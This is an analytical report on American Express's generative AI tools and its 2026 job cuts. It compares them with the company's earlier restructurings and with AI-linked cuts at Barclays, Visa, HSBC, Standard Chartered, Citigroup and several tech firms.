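The AI tools that American Express has publicly described mostly help people who answer customers, book travel or write software. The company says the tools have let it handle more business without adding service staff and finish software projects sooner. It expects the number of service staff to fall as people leave, but has not said that AI tools led it to lay anyone off. Studies of similar tools find gains, though usually smaller than would be expected from the company's most-quoted figure.

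### The tools and the company's figures

American Express has used AI to detect fraud and assess credit for about 15 years. Generative AI, which writes text and computer code, came much later. In his *2026 Chairman's Letter to Shareholders* (2026), Squeri said that nearly all employees had access to AI tools. The table lists the tools that matter most for staffing. The 2025 entries come from a post by the company's engineers (American Express, 2025), the March entries from Squeri's letter, and the July entries from a machine-made transcript, *American Express Q2 FY26 Earnings Call* (2026).

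| Date | Tool | Users | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Suggestions during a travel booking | Travel counselors | 88% report high satisfaction |
| September 2025 | Chatbot that answers staff questions from approved documents | Customer service staff | 98% of answers accurate (US, May 2025) |
| March 2026 | AI search in the mobile app | US cardholders | About 1 million inquiries a month |
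| March 2026 | Conversational agents to update the automated phone system | Callers | Pilot planned for 2026 |
| March 2026 | Classification of fraud claims | Fraud teams | Pilot, no figure |
| March 2026 | Coding assistants | More than 11,000 engineering staff | Coding cycle time down over 30% |
| July 2026 | Coding assistants | Engineering staff | Coding cycle time down 30–40% |
| July 2026 | New portal with AI built in | Card service representatives | Shorter calls expected, no figure |

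The first three results are weak evidence of how many people the company needs. Travel counselors may like a tool even if it does not help them book more trips in an hour. An accuracy of 98% is good, but a representative who asked the chatbot 25 questions a day would still get a wrong answer every two days on average, and would have to notice it. Some of the customers who typed the million app inquiries would never have phoned, and others probably phoned anyway.

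Sales staff also have tools that find prospects and research them before a call, and marketing staff have tools that shorten compliance reviews, but the letter gives no figures for either. The company also has a developer kit to prepare for AI agents that shop and pay on customers' behalf. According to Fortune (2026), the kit gives payment credentials only to verified agents.

### Why faster coding does not mean fewer engineers

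The coding figure is the most impressive in the table and the easiest to mistake for a cost saving. On the July call, an analyst asked when AI in customer service and internal functions would start to produce material savings. Squeri first cited the 30–40% cut in coding cycle time, but said "that's really not a savings" because it let the company do more. American Express had a long backlog of technology projects and was getting to them sooner.

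The 30% to 40% reduction is in cycle time, which usually means the time from starting a piece of work to finishing it, including any waiting, though American Express has not said exactly what it measures. Suppose a change to a program takes ten days, of which an engineer works on it for four and it waits for testing and approval for six. Cutting the wait to three days reduces cycle time by 30% but saves the engineer no work. The figure therefore can't be converted directly into jobs. Thirty to forty per cent of 11,000 engineers is 3,300 to 4,400 people, and it is a coincidence that this range includes the 3,500 job cuts.

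Even if the whole reduction were working time, it would apply only to coding, and engineers also design systems, attend meetings and fix faults. If coding took a third of their time, the saving would be 10% to 13% of their total hours, equivalent to the work of about 1,100 to 1,500 engineers. According to Squeri, the company used the time saved for more projects.

Independent measurements of coding tools vary widely. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues, combined three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Each employer gave a randomly chosen group access to an AI assistant that suggested code. Developers who used it completed about 26% more tasks, and the less experienced gained most. The researchers counted each change submitted for inclusion in the software as a completed task, so they could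 have missed differences in the size or quality of the changes.

The research group METR found the opposite in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). It randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 developers working on projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR tried again with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, though the plausible range was from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for newly recruited developers was 4% less. Many participants had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit.

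Coding tools have kept improving, so these studies may well understate how much they help American Express now. But the 2025 experiment is a good reason to distrust estimates based on how much faster engineers feel they work. A figure from the company's own project records would be better evidence, provided it compared similar projects from before and after engineers adopted the tools.

### How a disputed charge is resolved

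Customer service is harder to summarise in one number because a single case involves several kinds of work. Suppose a cardholder calls about a $240 hotel charge for a booking she says she cancelled. American Express has not fully described how it handles such cases, so the split below is based on the tools it has described and on what current software can do.

| Step | Software can | Staff still |
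|---|---|---|
| Answer the call | Ask what is wrong and check her identity | Take over if she wants a person |
| Find the charge | Show the date, merchant and booking | Help if she is unsure which charge it is |
| Sort the claim | Suggest whether it is fraud or a dispute with the hotel | Settle doubtful cases |
| Open the case | Find the right procedure and summarise the call | Check the summary and explain what happens next |
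| Contact the hotel | Send the request and track the deadline | Follow up unusual replies |
| Weigh the evidence | Compare her cancellation email with the hotel's terms | Decide when the two accounts conflict |
| Close the case | Post a refund and draft the letters | Deal with an appeal or complaint |

The company has described tools for parts of the first, third and fourth steps. In March, the phone agents and the fraud classifier were still being piloted or planned. Call summaries and the internal knowledge hub were already in use, according to PYMNTS's *AI Puts Payments Firms at a Crossroads*. Gary Kensey, who runs servicing technology, said in that article that the company wanted to make it "extremely simple" to reach a person, which limits how many calls software can handle without staff.

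US rules give a card issuer two billing cycles, and no more than 90 days, to resolve a billing dispute. The issuer may spend much of that time waiting for the merchant, so software may save staff several minutes on a case without getting the customer an answer much sooner.

Handle time, the time a representative spends on one inquiry, can also be misleading. Suppose that out of 100 disputes, 60 are simple and take ten minutes each, and 40 are hard and take 40 minutes each. Staff spend 2,200 minutes on them, an average of 22. If software resolves all the simple ones, staff spend only 1,600 minutes, or 27% less, but their average handle time rises to 40 minutes. The new portal could therefore shorten each call, while an AI phone agent could make the average staff call longer by taking the simple ones, and both could reduce the need for staff.

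### Measured gains in customer service

The best evidence is still a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, which compared support workers who had an AI assistant with those still waiting for it. The assistant suggested replies in text chats, and the worker decided whether to send them. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and by about 30% among the least experienced and least skilled workers. The most experienced became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

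The study is a useful comparison because American Express' chatbot for service staff is a similar tool. But the gain might be smaller at American Express if it has more long-serving staff. Some of the improvement in the study also came from workers handling more chats per hour, and people can often run several chats at once but not several phone calls.

*Generative AI in Action*, by Xiao Ni and colleagues, describes an experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Alibaba randomly gave some of its chat support workers an AI assistant that diagnosed problems and proposed solutions. Those workers worked faster and got better ratings from customers, but there was no clear change in how often customers came back for more help. This matters for staffing because a quick answer may not save any work if the customer has to ask for help again.

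These studies cover tools that assist a person, but Klarna, a Swedish payments company, let an AI assistant deal with customers directly. In February 2024, Klarna announced that the assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

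Klarna kept expanding the assistant after this move, which many accounts treat as a reversal. The Guardian reported that by November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff. Klarna's own workforce had fallen from 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907, mostly because it did not replace people who left. But outside contractors had provided much of its customer service, so the 853 figure is not a count of lost Klarna jobs and does not explain most of the fall in its headcount. The case suggests that AI can take over many simple inquiries, but that a company still needs people for the rest. American Express probably has more to lose from poor service than Klarna did, because many of its customers pay annual fees partly for personal attention.

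### Three ways to employ fewer people

When each employee can do more, a company can hire fewer people, leave posts empty when employees resign, or lay people off. The choice depends largely on how fast its business is growing and how many people leave anyway.

Suppose a company has 10,000 service representatives, 1,000 of them leave each year, and the work grows by 9%, the rate at which spending on American Express cards rose in the second quarter. The table shows what happens over the year at different productivity gains if the company employs only as many people as it needs.

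| Productivity gain | Staff needed | Hires | Layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,900 | 1,900 | 0 |
| 9% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 15% | 9,480 | 480 | 0 |
| 30% | 8,380 | 0 | 620 |

If productivity rose by 15%, as in the customer support study, the company's workforce would shrink by about 5% without any layoffs. The company would need layoffs only if productivity rose much faster than the amount of work, or if few people left. AI could also reduce the number who leave, since an earlier version of the Brynjolfsson study found that workers with the assistant were less likely to quit.

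Squeri's remarks in July fit the second and third rows. Adams summarised them as adding fewer representatives, but Squeri went further in the transcript. He said that the number of people serving customers "really hasn't grown" even as the business had, and that he expected it to decrease over time through attrition. So slower hiring had already happened, while attrition was a forecast. He gave no headcount for service staff, so the gain can't be calculated. He also didn't separate the effect of AI from that of customers doing more for themselves in the app.

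Anthony Devane, a senior customer service executive at American Express, said in an interview the previous September that the AI tools were not aimed at "significantly reducing headcount", CIO Dive reports. He was describing an intention at the time rather than making a promise, and his wording did not rule out smaller cuts.

Squeri also doubted in July that many companies had committed to actual savings from AI in 2026, or probably even in 2027. Le Caillec was more definite about the long run, saying on the same call that AI would play "a critical role" in lowering operating expenses as a share of revenue. Neither mentioned layoffs, but this is only weak evidence that they had none in mind, since executives are unlikely to reveal a restructuring when answering an analyst's question.

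Other employers seem to have relied on the gentler methods too. Gartner surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025 and reported in 2026 that only 20% had reduced staffing because of AI. Some of the rest may have avoided hiring, which a question about reductions would not show.

### Representatives, engineers and managers

PYMNTS's *Amex Plans Job Cuts, Sets AI Rules as Gen Z Spending Jumps* (2026) opens by reporting that American Express is cutting management layers and expanding AI in customer service. The October restructuring targets managers, but the customer service tools mainly change the work of employees who don't manage anyone.

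| Group | What the AI tools do | What the company has said about jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Service and travel staff | Find answers, suggest replies, summarise calls | Number flat, expected to fall through attrition |
| Engineers | Write and change code | Time saved goes into more projects |
| Managers | No specific tool described | Fewer layers, more people reporting to each manager |

AI could still reduce the number of managers indirectly. If each team leader supervises ten representatives, a company with 10,000 representatives needs 1,000 team leaders. Cutting the number of representatives to 9,480, as in the example of a 15% gain, would eliminate about 50 team leader posts. Raising the team size from ten to twelve would eliminate about 170, even with the same number of representatives. AI might make the larger teams workable, but American Express has not reported any such effect.

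The company has given no breakdown of the 3,500 jobs, so some may belong to service staff or engineers. If it is laying any of them off, it has gone beyond what Squeri described in July.

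## How does this cut compare with earlier ones at American Express?

The October 2026 cut is the smallest of the large rounds since 2008 for which American Express gave a number. The company announced about 11,000 job cuts in two rounds in 2008 and 2009, 5,400 in 2013 and more than 4,000 in 2015, all before generative AI. It named new technology as one of the reasons for the 2013 and 2015 cuts. Its workforce has since grown well beyond its earlier size, but mostly outside the United States.

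### Six rounds since 2008

| Announced | Jobs | Share of workforce | Charge | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | About 7,000 | About 10% | $404 million | Recession |
| May 2009 | About 4,000 | 6% | $182 million | Further savings as defaults rose |
| January 2013 | 5,400 | 8.5% | $400 million | Customers moving online, cost control |
| January 2015 | More than 4,000 | About 7.5% | $313 million | Efficiency, changing technology |
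| February 2016 | Not given | Not given | Not given | $1 billion cost programme |
| October 2026 | About 3,500 | About 5% | $336 million | Agility, fewer layers, preparing for automation |

American Express announced the 2008 round of 7,000 job cuts after four straight quarters of falling profit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AmEx to cut 7,000 global jobs*. American Express' *Portions of the Company's 2009 Annual Report to Shareholders* confirms the figure. The 2008 charge was larger than the $268 million of pre-tax income left for the quarter, whereas the 2026 charge barely reduced pre-tax income in a record quarter. In 2008 the company also published a savings target for 2009 of $1.8 billion, of which it expected $700 million to come from staffing and pay.

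The second round followed in May 2009, as more customers defaulted on their debts (East & Partners' *AMEX cuts jobs once again* (2009)). Together the two plans covered 17% of the workforce. American Express reported that headcount had fallen by only 8,200, or 12%, by the end of 2009. Business had recovered sooner than expected, and the company had moved more people into other posts. The 3,500 figure for 2026 is also a plan, and the final number could differ for similar reasons.

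In January 2013, the company said new jobs would limit the net cut to between 4% and 6% of its staff, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *American Express decides to cut 5,400 jobs* (2013). The largest reductions would be in travel. Sellers, citing an NPR report, writes that most of the cuts were in travel, but the largest share could have been well under half. American Express' *Annual Report 2013* (2014) also mentions merging similar functions and streamlining corporate staff groups. Sellers therefore contrasts the two cuts too sharply by placing the 2013 one in a single business line and the 2026 one in management.

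The January 2015 round is the closest parallel to 2026. It followed a year of record profit, and one-off gains helped pay for it. American Express made $626 million in 2014 by moving its business travel division into a joint venture, and $719 million before tax in the fourth quarter on its stake in Concur, a software company. It used most of both gains for restructuring, marketing and a renewed partnership with Delta Air Lines, according to its *Annual Report 2014*. The 2026 restructuring also drew on a gain from business travel, this time from selling the remaining stake. Kenneth Chenault, then chief executive, told shareholders that the 2015 cuts were meant to contain operating expenses and free up money to invest, and Squeri gave a similar reason in 2026.

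Press coverage in 2015, such as Snyder's *American Express to cut 4,000 jobs* (2015), linked the cuts to rising expenses. Expenses did rise by 3% in the fourth quarter of 2014, but they included the restructuring charge itself and extra marketing that the company had chosen to fund from the Concur gain. Excluding that charge and the travel division, operating expenses fell by 1%, according to Statementdog's transcript of the earnings call, *美國運通 (AXP) 2014 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

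The 2016 programme had a clearer commercial cause. American Express had lost its partnerships with the retailer Costco and Fidelity Investments, and planned to cut costs by $1 billion over two years (Fortune's *American Express to Overhaul Management, Cut Jobs* (2016)). It planned to reorganise management and consolidate marketing, but Chenault said he did not yet know how many jobs would go.

American Express had also cut management before 2016. The company said its 2008 round focused on "management and other positions that do not interact directly with customers" (American Banker, *AmEx Slashes 10% Of Workforce In $1.8 Billion Cutback*). It set out to reduce management in 2008, 2016 and 2026, so it does not need AI as a reason to do so. The repetition also suggests that the earlier efforts either removed fewer managers than intended or did not last.

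American Express has probably had other rounds besides these six. Sellers reports that Squeri said the 2026 charge was larger than the company's typical restructuring charge. It is smaller in dollars than the 2008 and 2013 charges, so he was presumably comparing it with smaller reorganisations that attract less attention.

### Is the 2026 cut unusually expensive?

Before adjusting for inflation, the 2026 round costs more per job cut than any of the earlier ones, but the adjustment changes the comparison. The last column below assumes that US consumer prices have risen by roughly 55% since the 2008 and 2009 rounds, 45% since the end of 2012 and 40% since the end of 2014.

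| Round | Charge per job at the time | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $58,000 | $89,000 |
| 2009 | $46,000 | $71,000 |
| 2013 | $74,000 | $107,000 |
| 2015 | $78,000 | $110,000 |
| 2026 | $96,000 | $96,000 |

The 2026 charge per job is 23% higher than in 2015 before adjusting for inflation, but about 12% lower after. The choice of price index hardly matters, because the charge per job fell in real terms by any index that rose more than 23% over the period.

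The figures are approximate. The 2015 charge covered "over 4,000" people, so the true cost per job was a little lower. The 2013 charge covered only some of the severance costs, so the true cost was probably higher. The 2009 charge is a net figure. Elsewhere, the accounts list restructuring charges of $199 million for that quarter, which would be about $50,000 per job.

The charge of $96,000 per job is ordinary by the company's own history and gives little indication of whether the cut is aimed at senior staff. The 2008 round also concentrated on managers, and it cost slightly less per job after inflation. More of the staff now work outside the United States, where pay and severance may be lower, so the average could hide a shift towards senior people.

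### Headcount after each round

The table shows the number of employees at the end of selected years, in thousands.

| Year | United States | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 32 | 36 | 68 |
| 2008 | 31 | 35 | 66 |
| 2009 | 28 | 30 | 58 |
| 2010 | 29 | 32 | 61 |
| 2012 | 27 | 37 | 64 |
| 2013 | 26 | 37 | 63 |
| 2014 | 22 | 32 | 54 |
| 2025 | 26 | 51 | 77 |

Headcount recovered by several thousand in the three years after 2009, partly because the company expanded its sales teams and started new businesses in 2010, and partly through acquisitions such as Loyalty Partner, a rewards business it bought in 2011. Some of the apparent growth in 2010 came from a revision to the 2009 figure. The company originally reported 58,000 employees for 2009, but its *Annual Report 2010* gives 59,200 for the same date. Headcount grew by 1,300 in 2010 when measured from the revised figure, compared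 with 2,500 from the original.

American Express's headcount fell by only 700 in 2013, from 63,500 to 62,800, although the company had planned a net cut of at least about 2,500. If it eliminated all 5,400 jobs in that round by December, it must have added about 4,700 elsewhere. Some of the new hires were compliance and risk managers, brought in after trouble with regulators over how the company sold extra services to cardholders.

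The biggest fall came in 2014, when headcount dropped by 9,300, or 15%. Most of this was probably not layoffs, because American Express moved its business travel operations, which it had owned outright, into the joint venture on 30 June 2014 and stopped counting their staff. The 4,000 job cuts it announced in January 2015 cannot explain the fall, because they were to take place over the following year. A restructuring in 2014 may have contributed.

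The transfer caused confusion at the time. Snyder compared the 2015 cuts with a workforce of 63,000, and elEconomista used 62,800, which it correctly dated to the end of 2013. By January 2015 the company employed about 53,500 people, so it was cutting about 7.5% of its staff rather than the 6% or 7% reported. Its later growth to 76,800 was therefore an increase of 44%, not the 22% implied by a starting figure of 63,000.

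That growth averaged 3.3% a year over eleven years. Some of it came from acquisitions, including Center, an expense-management software company that American Express bought in 2025. But a handful of software and restaurant-booking businesses are unlikely to account for 23,000 people, so most of the increase probably came from hiring. Counts from only the first and last years don't show how soon headcount recovered after the 2015 and 2016 cuts.

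About 19,000 of the additional employees work outside the United States and only about 4,000 work in it. American Express had roughly 6,000 fewer US employees at the end of 2025 than at the end of 2007, and 15,000 more elsewhere. The travel transfer explains part of the US decline, but the US count had already fallen from 32,000 to 26,000 before the transfer.

### Technology displaced work before AI

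In 2013, American Express openly attributed job losses to technology, describing travel as an industry "fundamentally reinvented as a result of the digital revolution". Customers who had once phoned a travel consultant could book flights themselves, so the company needed fewer people to handle bookings and fewer to support those staff. According to PhocusWire's *American Express cuts deep in travel as digital revolution bites*, the travel cuts fell mainly on positions that did not directly bring in revenue, so ordinary cost control also influenced which jobs were cut.

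The explanation in 2015 was broader. The chief financial officer, Jeff Campbell, said on the call that technology was becoming more powerful and less expensive, and was changing how merchants and cardholders wanted to deal with the company (Statementdog). A company could give much the same explanation about AI in 2026.

In 2013 and 2015, however, the company was responding to changes its customers had already made, and it could measure the drop in calls. In 2026, Le Caillec described automation that was mostly still ahead. The earlier cuts show that American Express does eliminate jobs when technology reduces the work, but they are weaker evidence that it can judge in advance which jobs it will not need.

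### Why the workforce might not grow back this time

If American Express added jobs at its average pace since 2014, it would replace the 3,500 in about seventeen months. That could easily happen, but the earlier recoveries depended on conditions that AI might change.

American Express's headcount grew by 44% from 2014 to 2025, mainly because the business kept needing more people. Spending on cards that carry the company's brand rose by 85% over the same period, from $1.02 trillion to about $1.90 trillion. US prices rose by roughly 35%, so spending grew by about 37% in real terms, which is less than headcount grew. Better apps, websites and data analysis did not reduce the number of employees the company used for a given amount of business. That may be partly because it took on more work for each customer, in both compliance and travel benefits.

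Card spending per employee, not adjusted for inflation, rose by about 2.4% a year. If card spending keeps growing by 8% a year, as it did in the third quarter of 2026, spending per employee would have to grow just as fast to keep headcount flat. That is more than three times the past rate, so AI would have to make a large difference throughout the company. Flat staffing in customer service may be an early sign of this.

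AI may also affect the jobs that grew after earlier cuts. In his letter for 2014, Chenault said the company was reducing jobs in some areas while hiring engineers, data scientists and compliance staff in others. Online booking took work from travel consultants but created work for programmers. Coding assistants now do part of that programming, and similar tools can help review documents for compliance. If the company's backlog of technology projects ran out, it would have less reason to hire engineers, and it is harder to name a department that would grow instead than it was after earlier cuts.

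## Which other companies made similar cuts, and what did they say about AI?

Barclays, Visa and several other financial companies also cut jobs in 2026. Most of them, or the reports about them, gave AI a bigger role in explaining the cuts than American Express did, though few of the large companies said AI had already taken over the work of the people leaving. Barclays said AI was making its staff more productive, but credited most of its savings so far to other changes. US employment in finance has fallen since 2025, mostly at insurers rather than at banks or card companies.

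### How the press grouped the cuts

Bloomberg seems to have compared the American Express cut with those at three other financial companies. *美國運通計劃全球裁員3500人*, an article in the Hong Kong business daily 信報 that relies heavily on Bloomberg's reporting, mentions Barclays, HSBC and Citigroup. It opens with Squeri seeking to control rising costs, and later says that several financial institutions have cut staff in recent months and that some of them attribute this to greater use of AI. The article therefore groups the companies because they are in the same industry and cut jobs at about the same time. It doesn't say that American Express blamed AI.

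Other outlets did link the cuts to AI. International Business Times' *American Express Becomes the Latest Company To Announce Massive Layoffs* (2026) attributes the layoffs to the "AI boom" in the rest of its headline. Rogers opened by calling the cuts "fueled by the technology's inexorable rise", although Squeri doesn't give AI as the reason in any of the remarks Rogers quoted.

The Wall Street Journal put costs first, reporting that American Express wanted to reduce costs, improve efficiency and prepare for the growing use of AI, according to Daily Voice. The Associated Press led with the rise in profits. *Barclays is latest to redirect spending toward AI* (Chapman, 2026), which the agency published the same day, lists companies whose layoffs or hiring cuts were "tied in some way" to heavy spending on AI. The list is broad enough to include Microsoft, which had offered voluntary buyouts,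 as well as Barclays, but it omits American Express. The omission may only reflect timing, since the list came out at 12:09 p.m. in New York, a few hours after the first reports of the cut.

Readers could therefore have got three different explanations from the same announcement. The Journal's explanation is the most complete because it includes both the savings and the preparation for AI that Le Caillec described.

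The Hong Kong article also reports that Squeri told Bloomberg Television that American Express had 78,000 employees, which meant that the cut would affect about 3,500 positions. The wording doesn't make clear whether Squeri gave the second number himself. But 5% of 78,000 is 3,900, so the 3,500 probably came from Squeri or someone else at the company, not from a journalist's calculation.

### Barclays and its union

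The British bank Barclays announced its cuts on 22 October, the day before American Express. It plans to cut about 5,000 of its 93,000 jobs, or roughly 5%, and had already cut 1,000 of the 5,000 since the start of the year. Like American Express, it was doing well at the time, with quarterly pre-tax profit up 12%.

Barclays' finance chief, Anna Cross, said that about 60% of the cuts were in support functions, "including fewer developers, as AI makes our people more productive". Bot Mutiny's blog post *Barclays to Cut About 5,000 Jobs as Executives Cite AI Productivity Gains* (2026) took the quotation from the Guardian. Only some of these roughly 3,000 support jobs are held by developers. *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026) introduced the same words with "meaning" instead of "including", which makes it sound as if all 3,000 were developers losing their jobs to AI.

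The bank's results announcement is also ambiguous. According to Chapman, it attributed the cuts to "organisational simplification and technology change efficiency driven by AI", where "driven by AI" could describe the whole phrase or only "technology change efficiency". The second reading is more likely, because Cross told analysts that the restructuring involved both a simpler organisation and the effects of AI, as reported by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 in *巴克莱宣布裁员5000人，英国工会斥其以AI为借口抛弃员工* (2026).

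Reporters asked the chief executive, C. S. Venkatakrishnan, how many of the cuts were directly linked to AI. He gave no number in the answer the Guardian quoted. He said that investment in technology and simpler processes was "driving the bulk of the efficiency gains" so far. He called AI the icing on the cake, but said it might matter more in future.

Barclays' savings target also suggests a programme that goes well beyond AI and job cuts. The bank expects gross savings of about £1.1 billion in 2027. If they all came from cutting the 5,000 jobs, each cut would have to save £220,000 a year, far more than a typical support employee costs. Much of the money must come from elsewhere, such as retiring old computer systems or spending less on suppliers.

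Barclays was also under pressure from investors, who had been unhappy with its spending in the first half of the year even though it had started a new cost-cutting plan in February, 财联社 reports. The bank now expects to spend about £600 million on restructuring this year, roughly twice its earlier estimate. That is about £120,000 ($160,000) per job cut, compared with $96,000 at American Express, though the Barclays figure may include more than severance pay.

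Unite, the union that represents bank staff in Britain, accused Barclays of using AI as an "excuse to discard its loyal and long-suffering workforce". Unite's general secretary, Sharon Graham, called the decision short-term and said employers should train people so they keep their jobs as technology changes. The union said it was in urgent talks with the bank.

Graham's complaint can mean that Barclays is AI washing, which is presenting job cuts as the result of AI when they have other causes. It can also mean that AI has changed the work, but Barclays chose to dismiss people instead of retraining them. Her word "excuse" suggests the first reading, but most of the rest of her statement fits the second, since she accepts that banks need to adopt new technology.

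Barclays responded to Cameron by pointing to its investments in staff, including £150 million for future skills by 2030. The bank addressed the complaint about training but not the accusation that AI was an excuse. The £150 million is a quarter of what it will spend on restructuring in 2026 alone, and amounts to about £1,600 per current employee over the whole period.

Venkatakrishnan's remarks weaken both the union's accusation and the headlines. If AI was only a secondary reason for the cuts, Barclays can hardly have been using it to explain away all 5,000, but it is also wrong to call them all AI layoffs. Carsten Maple, a professor at the University of Warwick, similarly told Cameron that the announcement showed AI beginning to influence employment in banking, but that it would be a mistake to attribute every job cut to it.

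### Visa, HSBC, Standard Chartered and Citigroup

Of these companies, Visa has the business most similar to American Express' network business. In July it announced that it would cut about 2,600 jobs, or 7% of its staff, mostly in technology and product teams. The chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said AI was helping to "shape the way work gets done at Visa", according to CNBC's *Visa Is Cutting 7% of Employees in Efficiency Push*. A person with direct knowledge of the decision told CNBC that AI was a significant factor but not the only one.

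The statements reported in the press don't show that Visa's job cuts will fund AI, although some coverage gave that impression. Payment Expert (2026) reported that McInerney had called AI one of Visa's "highest potential opportunities". But in the sentence it quoted from his memo to staff, he said only that the company was becoming more efficient "in order to reinvest" in those opportunities, without naming AI. The areas for investment that CNBC listed are wealthy customers, cross-border payments, business remittances and expansion into new places, though Visa may well be spending more on AI too.

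HSBC reportedly planned a much deeper cut in a smaller part of its business. Cameron writes that Bloomberg reported in October that the bank would eliminate about half of the management and specialist positions in its UK wealth division and reduce the number of financial advisers by 70%. Bloomberg's sources linked the cuts to a wider effort to use AI to serve affluent clients more efficiently. The percentages don't show how many people will go, and the details come from unnamed sources rather than from HSBC.

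HSBC is also reportedly considering cutting up to 20,000 jobs across the bank over the next few years, nearly a tenth of its workforce of just over 200,000. The AI explanation given for the wealth division does not necessarily apply to these broader cuts.

With its wealth cuts, HSBC appears willing to replace much of its personal advice with software. American Express, which also depends on affluent customers, has said it wants customers to be able to reach a person easily. Advising on investments is different work from resolving a disputed hotel charge, though, so if one approach succeeded and the other failed, that wouldn't show much about AI in general.

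Standard Chartered, a London-based bank that does most of its business in Asia, Africa and the Middle East, has the longest timetable, with plans to cut more than 15% of its back-office roles by 2030. Cameron reports 7,000 job cuts over four years and dates the announcement to about a month before Barclays', but it was probably made in May, since Chapman quotes the bank's explanation from that month. The bank said it was making wider use of automation, data analysis and AI to simplify its work and improve decisions.

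The long timetable could matter a great deal to employees. If 7,000 roles are 15% of the back office, the back office has about 47,000 roles, and the bank would need to cut about 1,750 a year, or less than 4% of them. Ordinary resignations and retirements could probably cover that, provided people left the jobs and locations the bank wanted to cut. An employer making the same reduction in six months has to rely much more on layoffs.

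Standard Chartered's chief executive, Bill Winters, faced criticism for remarks about AI replacing staff. That gives other executives a reason to speak more carefully, so their statements may reflect what they think the public will accept as well as what they expect AI to do.

Citigroup's main programme began before the others. In January 2024, it said it would cut about 20,000 jobs, around 8% of its workforce, by the end of 2026. Jane Fraser, the chief executive, was simplifying the bank and had reduced its management layers from 13 to eight. AI was not the reason for the original plan, though Citigroup has since expanded its use of AI, which may affect later cuts. Of the banks in Bloomberg's group, Citigroup set out to make the changes most like those at American Express, and its cuts are the hardest to attribute to AI.

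### How strong is each company's claim?

Two smaller financial technology companies made much stronger statements about AI than any of the banks. Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, is laying off more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told shareholders that "a significantly smaller team, using the tools we're building, can do more". Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, is cutting about 14% of its staff, partly because of AI. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said that engineers were finishing in days what used to take a team weeks.

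Even these statements are partly about the future. Dorsey referred to tools that Block was still building, and Armstrong wrote that Coinbase was adjusting "early and deliberately". Chapman attributes the 19% rise in Block's share price this year to the announcement. A rise like that gives executives a reason to credit AI for job cuts, although the criticism of Winters is a reason to avoid doing so.

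The table sorts the cuts by the role that each company, or the press in HSBC's case, gave to AI, starting with the strongest claims. It includes Meta and Pinterest because none of the financial companies clearly said that the savings would pay for AI.

| Role given to AI | Company | Jobs | Share of staff | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already does some of the work | Block | Over 4,000 | About 40% | 2026 |
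| Already does some of the work | Coinbase | Not given | About 14% | 2026 |
| Already does some of the work | Barclays | About 5,000 | About 5% | Began in early 2026 |
| Already does some of the work | Visa | About 2,600 | About 7% | Announced July 2026 |
| Expected to do the work | Standard Chartered | About 7,000 | Over 15% of back office | By 2030 |
| Expected to do the work | HSBC, UK wealth division | Not given | About half of managers and specialists, 70% of advisers | Reported October 2026 |
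| Expected to do the work | American Express | About 3,500 | About 5% | Not given |
| Savings will fund it | Meta | About 8,000 | About 10% | Announced April 2026 |
| Savings will fund it | Pinterest | Not given | Under 15% | Announced January 2026 |
| Mentioned only alongside the cuts | Citigroup | About 20,000 | About 8% | 2024 to 2026 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Barclays is in the first group because Cross said AI was making people more productive now, but that claim covers only part of the cut. Visa's place there depends largely on CNBC's unnamed source. Without that person's account, Visa could go in the last group, because McInerney talked about how people work and did not say that fewer of them are needed.

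American Express would also belong in the last group if we had only Squeri's quoted remarks, which don't connect AI with the cuts. But Le Caillec did connect them, so the company belongs in an earlier group.

American Express does not belong in the first group, because Le Caillec described automation that was still to come. It also differs from Meta and Pinterest. Pinterest told the US securities regulator that it was moving resources to AI-focused roles and products. Squeri wants to invest what American Express saves, but he did not promise to spend it on AI.

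Of the companies that expect AI to do the work they are cutting, American Express has the weakest case. Standard Chartered plans to automate the kind of back-office work that it is cutting. American Express plans to remove managers first and then automate processes, many of which other employees carry out, so AI may never do the eliminated jobs even if the automation succeeds.

### Layoffs, vacancies and buyouts

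The job numbers in the table don't show how many people each employer will dismiss. Barclays' figure is a reduction in full-time employees, so the bank could reach part of it by not replacing people who leave. CNBC described Visa's cuts as layoffs. Standard Chartered has four years to use attrition, and American Express has given no breakdown.

Some technology companies were clearer, giving separate figures for layoffs and unfilled jobs. Meta is laying off about 8,000 people and leaving about 6,000 jobs unfilled. A combined figure of 14,000 cuts would have been 75% higher than the number of people it is laying off. Snap, which owns Snapchat, is eliminating about 1,000 jobs and leaving another 300 vacancies unfilled.

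Microsoft chose a third method, planning to offer voluntary buyouts to about 8,750 people, or 7% of its US workforce. That is the number eligible, so far fewer could leave. Including all 8,750 in a count of announced cuts would overstate the effect, but including only those who accept would leave the buyouts out of the count when they are announced.

### Is employment in US finance falling?

A run of layoff announcements can make an industry appear to be shrinking faster than it is, because companies usually announce large cuts but not ordinary hiring, and some of the jobs may not be cut for years. Payroll figures include the hiring too.

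Rogers reports that Bureau of Labor Statistics data released in October 2026 showed US employment in financial activities down 129,000 from its peak in May 2025. That is about 1.4% of the sector's roughly nine million jobs. If the latest figure was for September, as is usual for an October release, the fall averaged about 8,000 jobs a month.

Most of the loss was in insurance carriers and related activities, so less than half of it, under 65,000 jobs, was in the rest of the sector, which includes real estate and property rental as well as banks and card companies. None of the companies in the table is mainly an insurer, so their announcements can't explain most of the decline.

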